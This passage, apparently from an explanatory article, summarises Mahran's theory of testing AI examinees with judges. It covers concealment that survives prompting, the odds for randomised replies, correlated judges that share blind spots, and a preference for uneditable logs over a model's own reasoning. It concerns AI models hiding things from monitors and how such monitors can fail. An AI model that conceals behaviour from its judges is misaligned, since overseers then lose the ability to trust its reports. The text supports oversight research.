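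The proofs also rely on idealised conditions, in which the examinee has no memory between questions and always gives the same reply to the same input, and the judge asks every possible question. Mahran relaxes one of these by allowing random replies. An examinee that can't tell two inputs apart then has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both, and its chance of doing so in five independent repetitions is below 0.1%. The theory doesn't include an estimate of how many questions a tester would need to find such a pair. No experiments have yet tested Mahran's own predictions, for example that prompting the examinee harder won't expose concealment that survives the prompting.

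Another judge adds information only if it notices a difference that the existing judges miss, which may be the most useful result for people designing tests. Asking the same model to judge ten times doesn't do this, though it may average out random mistakes. The same concern applies to Marro and colleagues' critic models, because eight models that all miss the same kind of error are no better than one at finding it. Mahran recommends evidence that the examinee can't influence, such as a computer log it can't edit. A model's written reasoning is less independent, because the model writes it along with the answer.
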